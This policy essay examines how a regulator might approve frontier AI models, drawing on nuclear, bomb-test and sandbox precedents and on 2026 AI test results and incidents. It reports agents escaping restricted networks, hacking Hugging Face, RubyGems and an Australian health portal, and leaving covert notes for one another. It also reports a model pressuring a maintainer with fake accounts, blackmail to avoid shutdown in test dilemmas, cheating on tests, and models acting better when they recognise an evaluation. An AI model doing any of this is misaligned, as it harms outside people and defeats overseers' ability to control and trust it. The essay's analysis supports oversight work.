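A developer that uses one AI model to monitor another could make the same error by multiplying their failure rates, because two models with similar training may share a blind spot.

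The method has also produced overconfident estimates. The first large American assessment, in 1975, put the chance of a core meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. Expert reviewers concluded in 1978 that it had greatly understated the uncertainty, and the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the assessment's summary in January 1979, two months before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. By the end of 2011, the world's power reactors had suffered three major core accidents in roughly 14,500 reactor-years, or about one per 5,000 reactor-years. Reactor designs varied too much for this record to be a fair test of the American estimate, but it gives regulators some check on their calculations. There is no comparable operating record for loss of control of AI, and there are no failure rates for the "parts", such as how often a model would try to escape or how often a monitor would miss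 the attempt.

The NRC also stations inspectors at every nuclear plant. They can go anywhere on the site at any time, and the agency rotates them so they don't become too close to the operator. They still miss problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC had let the operator postpone an inspection by several weeks, and its own inspector general concluded that concern about the operator's costs had strongly influenced that decision.

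Critics blame licensing for much of nuclear power's cost. NuScale, which designs small reactors, said it spent more than $500 million on its application for design approval, and the review took over three years. But licensing does not explain all the delays and overruns. The two newest reactors at Plant Vogtle in Georgia received their licence in 2012, then finished about seven years late at more than twice the original budget. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) found that safety rules accounted for only part of the rise in American construction costs, and problems such as low labour productivity also contributed.

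A 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists casts doubt on how well nuclear analogies apply to AI, because AI development is spread over tens of firms and countries. Resident inspectors would be practical at a few large developers, but they could not monitor copies of a model running elsewhere.

### The atomic bomb

In the summer of 1942, physicists led by Robert Oppenheimer met at Berkeley to discuss atomic bomb designs. One of them, Edward Teller, worried that an explosion might heat the air enough to fuse its nitrogen nuclei. If the fusion released enough heat, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Oppenheimer took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Hans Bethe, another of the physicists, calculated that igniting the atmosphere was "incredibly unlikely". He recalled this in an interview that Horgan (2023) reproduces in *Oppenheimer, Bethe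 and the Doomsday Hypothesis*.

The best-known version of the calculation is an August 1946 Los Alamos report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It came more than a year after the first test, so it cannot have persuaded anyone to go ahead with it. The report compares the energy released by nitrogen fusion with the energy the hot air would lose as radiation. Where the physicists lacked data, they deliberately exaggerated the danger, for example by assuming that nitrogen nuclei react very easily. Even so, the losses were always greater than the gains, by a factor of at least about 1.6. The historian Alex Wellerstein, whose comment Horgan also reproduces, notes that this lowest ratio was at a temperature far beyond the reach of any planned weapon.

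Popular accounts misstate how certain the report's conclusion was. Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023) says the report found no risk of a chain reaction. The report's last page calls a spreading reaction "unreasonable to expect", but recommends further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. In *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024), Wiescher and Langanke make the opposite mistake of taking the report's summary to mean that much larger bombs might still be dangerous. The summary's next sentence, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, rules out a chain reaction in air even for those bombs.

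Compton would have gone ahead only if the risk of destroying the world was at most three in a million, according to a passage that Inside Science quotes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, based on an interview with him. Another story treats this limit as the scientists' estimate of the risk. Horgan misreports the figure as one in three million. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, Compton's limit would have allowed an expected loss of up to 7,000 lives. Bethe denied that there was any chance at all.

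The Manhattan Project's scientists seem to have differed in how much they worried that the bomb test would kill everyone. Bethe told Horgan that the idea never crossed his mind at the test, but according to Bethe, Compton was still uneasy years later because he had never seen the calculations. A LessWrong post, *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment*, calls it entirely false that the project tested the bomb while unsure whether everyone would die, which is right about Bethe but less clearly right about Compton. Wiescher and Langanke add that nobody had measured the relevant reaction before the test. Experiments in the 1950s showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than the 1946 report had assumed. Wellerstein suspects that Bethe later played down how seriously people had taken the problem.

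In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) praises the scientists for investigating the danger but criticizes how they did it. Wartime secrecy ruled out external review, and the scientists badly wanted the bomb to work. Ord says a handful of scientists in one country arguably had no right to decide for humanity whether the checking was good enough. He suggests they could have asked a separate team to repeat the analysis, and another to make the best case against going ahead.

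Experts of this quality did make serious errors. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, Los Alamos scientists assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion, and the bomb was three times as powerful as predicted. The possibility of such errors can matter more than the calculated risk. Suppose a calculation rules out ignition, but there is a 1% chance that it contains a major mistake, and a one in 1,000 chance of ignition if it is mistaken. The overall risk is then one in 100,000, more than three times Compton's limit.

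Even so, the physicists had an advantage over today's AI developers. They understood energy and radiation well enough to reach a reassuring answer even when they made pessimistic assumptions about what they did not know. AI developers have no comparable theory that would let them set a limit on what a highly capable model might do.

### Financial sandboxes

Financial sandboxes, unlike those in economic models, usually relax existing rules for selected firms, so they are as much a way to promote innovation as to control risk.

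Regulatory sandboxes have been in use for a decade, but Allen's *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025) finds little evidence about whether they improve regulation. The better studies measure benefits to the firms. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that joining the British sandbox helped young companies raise money, but they could not rule out that investors simply treated admission as a stamp of approval. These studies don't show whether regulators learned anything useful or whether the public gained, but they don't show that sandboxes fail either.

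Allen gives several reasons to doubt regulatory sandboxes. Firms volunteer, so regulators learn nothing about those that stay away. An agency may start to want the firms it selects to succeed, and become reluctant to share bad news with other agencies. A study of cryptocurrency sandboxes in Canada found that regulators tended to act only when a risk resembled a familiar one or after consumers had suffered serious harm. An international network's first round of cross-border trials drew 38 applications, but only two firms reached live testing.

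The European Union requires its member states to set up sandboxes for AI. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* reports that only one of the 27 states had a working sandbox in May 2026, when negotiators provisionally agreed to postpone the deadline by a year, to August 2027. Koh and Sanguanmoo's firm limit does not depend on the regulator learning from the trial, but policies that do depend on it have much less support from experience. Phased drug trials are a better precedent for those policies than sandboxes, because the regulator requires the trials and decides in advance what they must measure.

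### What the established systems share

Drug, aircraft and reactor regulation have four useful features in common, which frontier AI has only in part.

| Feature | Medicines, aircraft and reactors | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A stable product | A molecule, aircraft type or reactor design | A developer can freeze a version, but new training or tools may change its behaviour |
| Outside access to testing | Registered trials, certification plans, resident inspectors | Developers largely decide what outsiders see |
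| A record of failures | Side effects, crashes, faulty components | Many smaller failures, but no loss of control |
| A way to stop use | Recall, grounding, shutdown | Reliable only while the developer controls every copy |

Legislation could supply much of what is missing from the first two rows. It could require a new review after major changes, make developers register their tests, and put inspectors inside the largest companies. The MAX case suggests that the regulator would also need enough experts of its own to notice what a developer had left out. Security rules could help keep copies under control, though they might fail against the systems for which they matter most.

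The record of failures is harder to replace. Reactor engineers can estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened because they have data on how often pumps and valves fail. The physicists who developed the atomic bomb had no such data, but they had a well-tested theory. A regulator assessing the risk of losing control of an AI has neither, so she relies much more on tests of the models themselves.

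## What tests of AI models can tell a regulator

Capability tests measure what an AI model can do, such as whether it could break out of the computer system that contains it. Behaviour tests measure what the model tends to do when it has the chance, such as whether it goes against its instructions. Because loss of control requires both the ability and the tendency, strong evidence that a model lacked either would reassure a regulator. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, runs both kinds of test. AISI describes finding out whether models will misbehave as "a significantly harder scientific problem" than finding out what they can do.

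### Whether a model could escape

A model would probably need to be good at hacking to copy itself to an outside server or switch off its monitors. AISI measures hacking ability with cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must break into through a long series of steps without human help. AISI also has more specific tests, including one from March 2026 of whether AI agents can break out of the isolated environments they run in.

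AISI's hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, is a hardened company network with no planted way in. AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 1, 2026) that these two OpenAI models had compromised the network in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra did so at a median cost of $168. The conditions favoured the models, because their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave them extra access at the start.

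An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded on Zero Energy. AISI was still testing it in July, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level of hacking ability. So a regulator who concluded from GPT-5.6 Sol's failures that OpenAI's models could not break into a hardened network would have been wrong within a few months at most.

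Results on AISI's easier ranges went out of date just as quickly. No model had completed even the small, weakly defended range until Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did in April. A month later, a newer version completed that range in six of ten attempts and a second, previously unsolved range in three of ten, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. An approval that depends on a model being unable to do something should therefore apply only to the version the regulator tested, and expire unless somebody repeats the test.

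A result can also become outdated even if the model doesn't change. Testers usually cap the computing power an agent may use on a task, and AISI found that raising the cap changes how capable a model appears. A user who gives a model more computing power may get it to do something that it failed to do for the regulator.

Scores can also overstate a model's ability. AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in all of its hacking tests, so a regulator should read the record of a successful run before believing the score. If the record shows no cheating, the success proves that the model has the ability under the conditions of the test. A failure could mean that the model lacks the ability, or only that the testers gave it too little time or the wrong tools.

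### The July 2026 incident

A capability test that went wrong produced some of the best evidence about how models behave. From July 25 to 28, 2026, AISI used AI agents to make 122 attempts at two hacking challenges. In its technical report, quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), AISI reported 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model available only to selected organizations, did so in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

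Mythos 5's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In the worst case, it instead tried to add harmful code to a real, unrelated software project, and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, and AISI knows of no harm to anyone. AISI's *Incident Report* says its security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28.

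AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and disabled some safety filters to see everything they could do. It had also set up the tasks incorrectly, so they had no apparent solution. Cyber Daily reports that this pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. Nobody had told the models to leave outsiders alone, and AISI said it had not previously been clear that models trained to behave well needed such an instruction. These conditions make the incident a poor guide to how often models misbehave in ordinary use, although ordinary users also set impossible tasks and forget to say what is off limits.

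### Replaying the incident

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes in full a set of experiments to find out whether Mythos 5 attacked because it had good reason to think its target was part of the exercise. During the incident, it had called the people it was targeting "personas". AISI (2026) published a summary of the experiments in October, titled *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*.

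A long task produces more text than a model can handle at once, so the software periodically replaces the record with a summary. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the harmful code and removed wording that wrongly described real people as simulated. They added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, and let the model continue. A simulator with no internet access responded to the model's actions.

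With all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in every run. The researchers then added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, and it continued in three of 25 runs. They counted preparing an attack as continuing it, so some of these runs may have ended without an attempt to deliver harmful code.

The researchers also stopped the model at the same point and asked it about the plan. Once the summary contained about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Yet it attacked just as often when they let it continue working. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also frequently attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that a real person would be harmed. When the question was whether the maintainer was real, only three models, including Mythos 5, showed a clear gap between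 their answers and their actions.

A test that only asked Mythos 5 what would be acceptable would therefore have given a misleadingly good result. A model's account of how it would behave is no more reliable than a developer's unverifiable assurances, so a regulator needs to see what the model does.

Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for believing that its target was simulated. 90% of its answers on this point relied on the presence of a file that programmers commonly write for AI coding assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave, all of which favoured the conclusion that let the model continue with its plan. They suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks so strongly that it distorted the model's reasoning, but they acknowledge that their evidence is indirect.

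Anthropic ran its own replays from a particular point in the transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them, while three other models did so in between 0% and 13%. The two sets of percentages are not directly comparable because the setups differed, but Mythos 5 did worst in both.

### The same behaviour in 100 scenarios

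The results of replaying one incident may not apply to others, so AISI built a broader behaviour test with 100 simulated hacking challenges. The model starts each challenge with a target it is allowed to attack and a summary of earlier failed attempts. The test measures how far the model goes towards attacking outsiders instead, from investigating them to trying to deliver harmful code.

| Model | Developer | Runs | Runs in which it tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it held back |
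|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
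| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, apparently for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside the task, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would not work. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's tendencies might overcome the obstacles to an attack. OpenAI's next two models in the table attacked more often, but they also differed from GPT-5.5 in other ways.

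### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a model fails with probability f each time someone uses it, and the runs of a test are independent. The probability of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − f)ⁿ. Statisticians set this equal to 5% to find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result. The answer is

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

If a model completes 3,000 test runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is one in 1,000. A model that failed at that rate would have about a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 runs, and a model that failed more often would have a smaller chance. A regulator therefore could not safely assume that the true rate was below one in 1,000.

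The bound is about 1% for Opus 5.5, which had no attempted deliveries in 300 runs, and about 0.6% for GPT-5.5, with 500 runs. These bounds are probably too low, because the runs were not fully independent. AISI ran the same 100 scenarios three times for Opus 5.5 and five times for GPT-5.5. If every run of a scenario had the same outcome, the test would amount to 100 independent runs, and the bound for both models would be about 3%.

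After release, people may use a model far more often than anybody could test it. If they used it ten million times a day, a failure rate of one in 1,000 would mean 10,000 failures a day. To show that the model would fail less than once a day, the regulator would need about 30 million test runs without a failure.

Her limit on the probability of catastrophe is even harder to verify this way. Suppose people will use a system a billion times, and she accepts at most a 0.1% chance of catastrophe across all those uses. The chance per use must then be below one in a trillion, which would take three trillion clean runs to show. Most failures would not be catastrophic, and if only one in a million were, three million clean runs would be enough. But nobody has evidence for that one-in-a-million figure.

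Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives some idea of how rare real failures can be. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents of unauthorized access to outside systems. If each incident counts as one run, about one run in 47,000 had an incident. At that rate, a test with 3,000 runs would have about a 6% chance of including at least one. The search also missed a fourth incident because it did not cover every transcript with internet access.

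### Test runs differ from ordinary use

The 3/n rule also assumes that test runs are a random sample of the ways people will use the model. Suppose 1% of real tasks are impossible, and a model breaks the rules in 10% of those but never otherwise. It would fail once in 1,000 uses on average. Testers who used only solvable tasks would never see a failure, however many tests they ran.

AISI's results show how much a test's starting point matters. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver harmful code in the 100 scenarios, but it frequently continued the attack in the replays. The two results do not contradict each other, because the replays began with an attack already under way and preparation counted as continuing it. A regulator who saw only one of the results could misjudge the model.

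Tests can also miss misconduct by ending too soon. Of Opus 4.8's 200 runs, 153 ended early because its long reasoning used up the amount of text it could process. Järviniemi and colleagues think its rate of misconduct might have been higher in longer runs. Short runs are a particular problem when testing for loss of control, because the feared failures could come late in long tasks, after many small steps.

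Testers also have to choose which kinds of misbehaviour to look for. In April 2026, Souly, Kirk and colleagues reported in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that they had found no confirmed case of any of the four models they tested sabotaging safety research. This is useful evidence about sabotage, but it does not show whether those models would attack strangers when a task proves too difficult. AISI designed a test for that only after the July incident.

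### When a model recognizes a test

A model that recognizes a test could mislead a regulator by behaving better during the test than it would in ordinary use. This could happen without any intent to deceive, since training might have taught the model to be more careful in situations that look like tests.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from both. Given one example of each, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rank the test as more test-like 83% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and the human comparison group scored 92%.

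In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. They trained OpenAI's o3 not to act covertly, and its rate of covert actions across a set of unfamiliar tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often reasoned that they were being tested, and experiments that varied this awareness showed that it made covert behaviour less common. The researchers therefore could not rule out that this awareness accounted for part of the improvement.

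Agents can also find clues in their surroundings. In April 2026 AISI reported that it had put an open-source agent in an isolated environment on its research platform and taken steps to hide the location from the agent. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

In its October study, AISI looked in the models' written reasoning for two suspicions that can bias a result in opposite directions. A model that thinks the outside world is simulated may attack more freely than it would in real life, so the test exaggerates the danger. The test may understate the danger if a model suspects that its conduct is being tested and behaves better than usual.

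Mythos 5 considered the possibility of a conduct test in only 2% of runs, although it recognized one 45% of the time when the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for. Newer Anthropic models raised the possibility much more often. They also attacked far less, with the rate falling from 60% for Mythos 5 to zero for Opus 5.5. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the fall came from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests.

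In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included a correct statement that the results of its actions were fabricated. The figure was 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10% for every other model. GPT-6 Astra's attack rate of 32% is therefore weaker evidence about what it would do to real people, but its attacks still went beyond its instructions.

A model's misbehaviour can be harmful even when the model believes nothing is real, because that belief can be false, as it was for Mythos 5 in July. Järviniemi and colleagues report that OpenAI has found reasoning of this kind in 0.76% of its internal traffic. They advise testers to treat misconduct as important evidence even if the model has written that it is in a simulation.

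A model's ability to recognize tests can change a regulator's decision. Suppose she starts with a 1% chance that a model is dangerous and accepts at most 0.1%. A series of tests would expose 95% of dangerous models that did not recognize them, and a safe model always passes. If no dangerous model recognizes the tests, a clean result lowers the chance of danger to 0.05%, and she approves. If a dangerous model has an 80% chance of recognizing the tests and behaving well on all of them, a clean result lowers the chance of danger only to 0.81%, and she refuses. Repeating the tests would barely help, because a model that recognized them once would probably do so again.

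Researchers are trying to make tests harder for models to recognize. In January 2026 Anthropic released a new version of Petri, the tool that runs AISI's scenarios, with changes intended to make its simulations more realistic. Another approach is to start from real transcripts, as AISI does in its replays. But AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its main replay results because the model suspected a simulation too often for the researchers to trust its results, so a method that works on one generation of models may fail on the next.

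### Training to the test

A developer can also improve a model's score by training it on cases like those in the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines how such training affects a model's behaviour in other situations. Its test put older Claude models in fictional dilemmas where misconduct would help them reach a goal. In one, a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

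Kutasov and colleagues first trained a model on about 10,000 cases similar to those in the test, in which it had behaved well. This reduced its rate of misconduct on the test only from 22% to 15%. When the training examples also explained why the good choice was right, the rate fell to about 3%, and with a larger set of examples to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misconduct on separate automated audits. The researchers call this method risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without making it much rarer in general.

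Training worked better when the researchers used conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave good advice, even though the model itself faced the dilemma in the test. This training produced the same improvement on the test with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on an audit. Two models could therefore have the same excellent test score even if only one had improved more widely.

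This has already happened with a model that Anthropic released. After training on cases similar to the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed people on it, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the research, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on this test, whereas Opus 4 blackmailed people in up to 96% of cases. Anthropic still acknowledges that its audits cannot yet rule out Claude choosing to take catastrophic action on its own.

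If a regulator announced her behaviour tests in advance, every applicant would have a reason to train on them, and a developer could do so while sincerely trying to make its model safer. She would do better to publish the standard but keep the scenarios secret until after her decision. She would also need a steady supply of new scenarios, since a developer that runs a test on its own computers can see what is in it. Because secrecy would prevent applicants from checking beforehand whether the test was fair, they should be able to examine the scenarios and appeal afterwards.

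The regulator should also know how each test an applicant cites relates to the model's training. In September 2026 OpenAI amended the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety document for the model, to clarify which tests of conduct its staff had built after training. It added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Both disclosures were voluntary, and an approval rule could require them.

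### Why danger is easier to prove than safety

A regulator can check a finding of danger by repeating the test. If she ran 50 of AISI's scenarios on the same version of Mythos 5, she should see about 30 attempts to deliver harmful code. If she saw none, she would have good reason to doubt the original result. Training to the test does not undermine such a finding, because a developer has no reason to train a model to fail. The same is true when a model completes a cyber range. These results are verifiable evidence that a model has a dangerous ability or tendency under stated conditions, but they do not give the probability of a catastrophe.

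A regulator could not do this checking without the developer's cooperation. AISI had access to the models' full written reasoning and could run them with their hacking safeguards switched off. The reasoning revealed the suspicions and bad arguments behind the attack rates, but it is imperfect evidence because it comes from the model under investigation and nobody can reliably verify it. A regulator would need a legal right to the same access and assurance that the version she tested was the one the developer meant to use.

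Safety is harder to prove than danger because it is a claim about every situation the model will meet, including those no tester has thought of. The regulator can get verifiable evidence only for narrower claims, for instance that a particular version failed to break out of a particular environment in 1,000 attempts with a stated budget. Such a result might justify an approval limited to the same conditions.

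She could also ask how often a test catches models that are known to be dangerous. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that it had trained models to sabotage the company overtly, and that its audits before release could catch them. Such results would improve her estimate of how likely a dangerous model is to pass. The estimate would probably still be too low, because a model trained to sabotage openly should be easier to catch than one that conceals what it is doing.

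## What incidents before and after release show

Incidents can reveal dangers that nobody designed a test for. In 2026, AI agents from several developers broke into other organizations' computer systems. Like the UK institute's July incident, the main cases happened during training or testing, so a rule requiring approval only before public release would not have prevented them.

### An agent that reached the internet in September

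On September 20, OpenAI was training an agent to identify a person from biographical clues. The agent was supposed to have only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it tested its network restrictions and found that the system for looking up web addresses could still reach the live internet. It used this system to contact a public chatbot, as Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* describes. It first sent a test question about the capital of France, then 18 more questions. Fourteen contained clues from the task, and four asked how to get wider access to the web.

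OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The run did not stop automatically as it should have, which left staff confused about whether it should stop. They ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced that staff would pause a run immediately if they could not dismiss an alert as false within 30 minutes, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported.

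OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. It also abandoned the model involved, although it said training had already been correctly penalizing this behaviour. It has since built a central control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

The agent did no known damage, but its actions disproved part of OpenAI's safety case, the structured argument that the training was safe enough to run. OpenAI had wrongly assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, though it was right that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. A regulator could have checked both assumptions before training began, without knowing anything about the model's tendencies. Testers could have probed the network from inside and staged a false alarm to see whether the run stopped. The results would have been verifiable evidence about the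 company's controls, which is easier to get than evidence about what a model will do.

### Weeks of warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's platform, where people share AI models and data, during a test of whether the agents could find and exploit software flaws. They had worked out that the platform might hold the test's answers.

The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they could fetch software packages from an internal store. In May, some agents whose tasks were impossible offline began using the store to leave one another notes, such as a request for a missing file. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several warnings that came between then and the breach.

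| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Reached the internet through a flaw in the store | An internal team noticed some of this activity, but testing continued |
| June 26–27 | Took administrator control of the store and scanned the research network | Staff investigated an alert and advised that the test need not stop |
| July 4–5 | Overloaded the store until it failed | Staff discovered the takeover, shut down the store, blocked the flaws they had found and resumed hacking tests on July 7 |
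| July 8–13 | Found another way to the internet, then broke into Hugging Face | Staff did not notice |
| July 19 | Took control of some of OpenAI's own research systems | Staff investigated an alert and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

Inside Hugging Face, the agents went from running code on one machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. They also downloaded four private collections of code.

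Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 20 the two companies compared the stolen credentials and realized they were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI told the public on July 21.

When OpenAI responded on July 5, it treated the takeover mainly as a software problem, and the leaders responsible for incident response did not realize how significant the agents' communication was. A regulator who heard only that the company had found and blocked a flaw would probably have been reassured too. But the agents had another route to the internet within days. They also left keys and code in the store, which agents running a different model found on July 19 and used to regain administrator access.

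OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring. According to Business Today, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach. This is encouraging, but OpenAI expanded the monitoring after learning how this attack worked, so the replay was an easier test than a new attack would be.

People still disagree about whether the model reached the "Critical" level in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. The 2025 version, then in force, required safeguards during development for any model at that level, whether or not the company planned to release it. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that if this breach did not qualify, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines*, 2026).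 The article also gives the opposing view that the threshold might require a more severe flaw, such as one giving deep control of an operating system.

### Attacks that took months to come to light

On May 11, OpenAI agents began flooding RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, with malicious uploads. RubyGems had to suspend new sign-ups for several days. The agents ran their own code on a related documentation site, apparently to collect British local government documents that were already public. They also tried to steal users' credentials. At the time, Risky Bulletin's *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff* treated the incident as an ordinary malicious attack.

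Four months later, on September 11, researchers at the non-profit Nightingale Collective traced the attack to OpenAI. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their name or author field, and the agents' methods matched those in another OpenAI incident, in which agents had turned a German wiki into a message board. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*, the researchers understood that OpenAI had never told RubyGems. If so, Willison (2026) points out in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, either OpenAI still could not find the attack in its own records or it knew and kept quiet. Either would be a problem for a regulator who depends on the company's reports.

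OpenAI said its agents were carrying out "benign tasks", while a member of RubyGems' security team had called the event a major malicious attack. Both could be right, since an agent can use harmful methods to carry out a harmless task. The Standard's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* reports that RubyGems found no evidence that the attempted theft succeeded and could not determine whether AI agents had made the packages.

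In June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. It read internal program files and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. The government's systems did not detect the breach.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delays from documents released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On September 10, 84 days after the breach, it emailed the agency that runs the portal. The email went to a public tip inbox, and staff did not see it until the next day. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. Albanese announced it on September 23 and said three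 other government websites might be affected. Outlook India's *Australia Says OpenAI Agent Hacked Government Health Portal, Accessed Health Data Files* quotes OpenAI as acknowledging activity on several Australian government sites, but Albanese said nobody had confirmed that the agent broke into the other three.

Other developers found similar cases once they looked. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reported the three cases of unauthorized access from its transcript search, and it reported the fourth in September. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, says Meta also reported that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system after an independent testing company set up the model's internet access incorrectly. Having an outside company run tests therefore does not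 make them safe.

### Where the point of approval should lie

The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Regulators would not have reviewed it under a rule that required approval only before public release. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Customers could use a version of that model with safeguards, but the agents in the test ran with reduced safeguards. The same model can be acceptable as a product and dangerous in its developer's laboratory, so an approval should specify the conditions of use as well as the model.

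Suppose training and testing a system carry a 0.3% chance of catastrophe, and public use adds 0.1%. Even a regulator who made perfect decisions at public release could remove only a quarter of the total risk. Nobody knows the real proportions, but the incidents make it hard to assume that the share before release is negligible.

A check before release is still useful. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and too willing to act without the user's permission. Those faults would have affected customers directly.

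Internal use can also supply evidence for the decision about release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's existing tests had missed and that appeared only when staff began limited use of a model built for long tasks. The company paused access. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that in one failure the model escaped its isolated environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. A regulator who banned internal use until a model had passed every test would lose this evidence. She could instead let a small group use the model with restricted access, and widen the access as evidence accumulated.

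The main objection to earlier approval is that it would be expensive and would delay research. OpenAI says that meeting higher security standards in its research environments has caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". An outside review would add to both, and much of the delayed research would be harmless or would improve safety. A regulator could not examine billions of runs one at a time, so it would have to approve a research facility and its rules, and individually review only the largest training runs or the most capable models.

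Earlier approval is also harder to enforce, because training and internal tests happen out of public view and a developer that ignored the rule could gain time over one that obeyed it. Outsiders traced the RubyGems attack only after the damage was done. To catch violations sooner, a regulator would need inspectors and access to the developer's experiment records.

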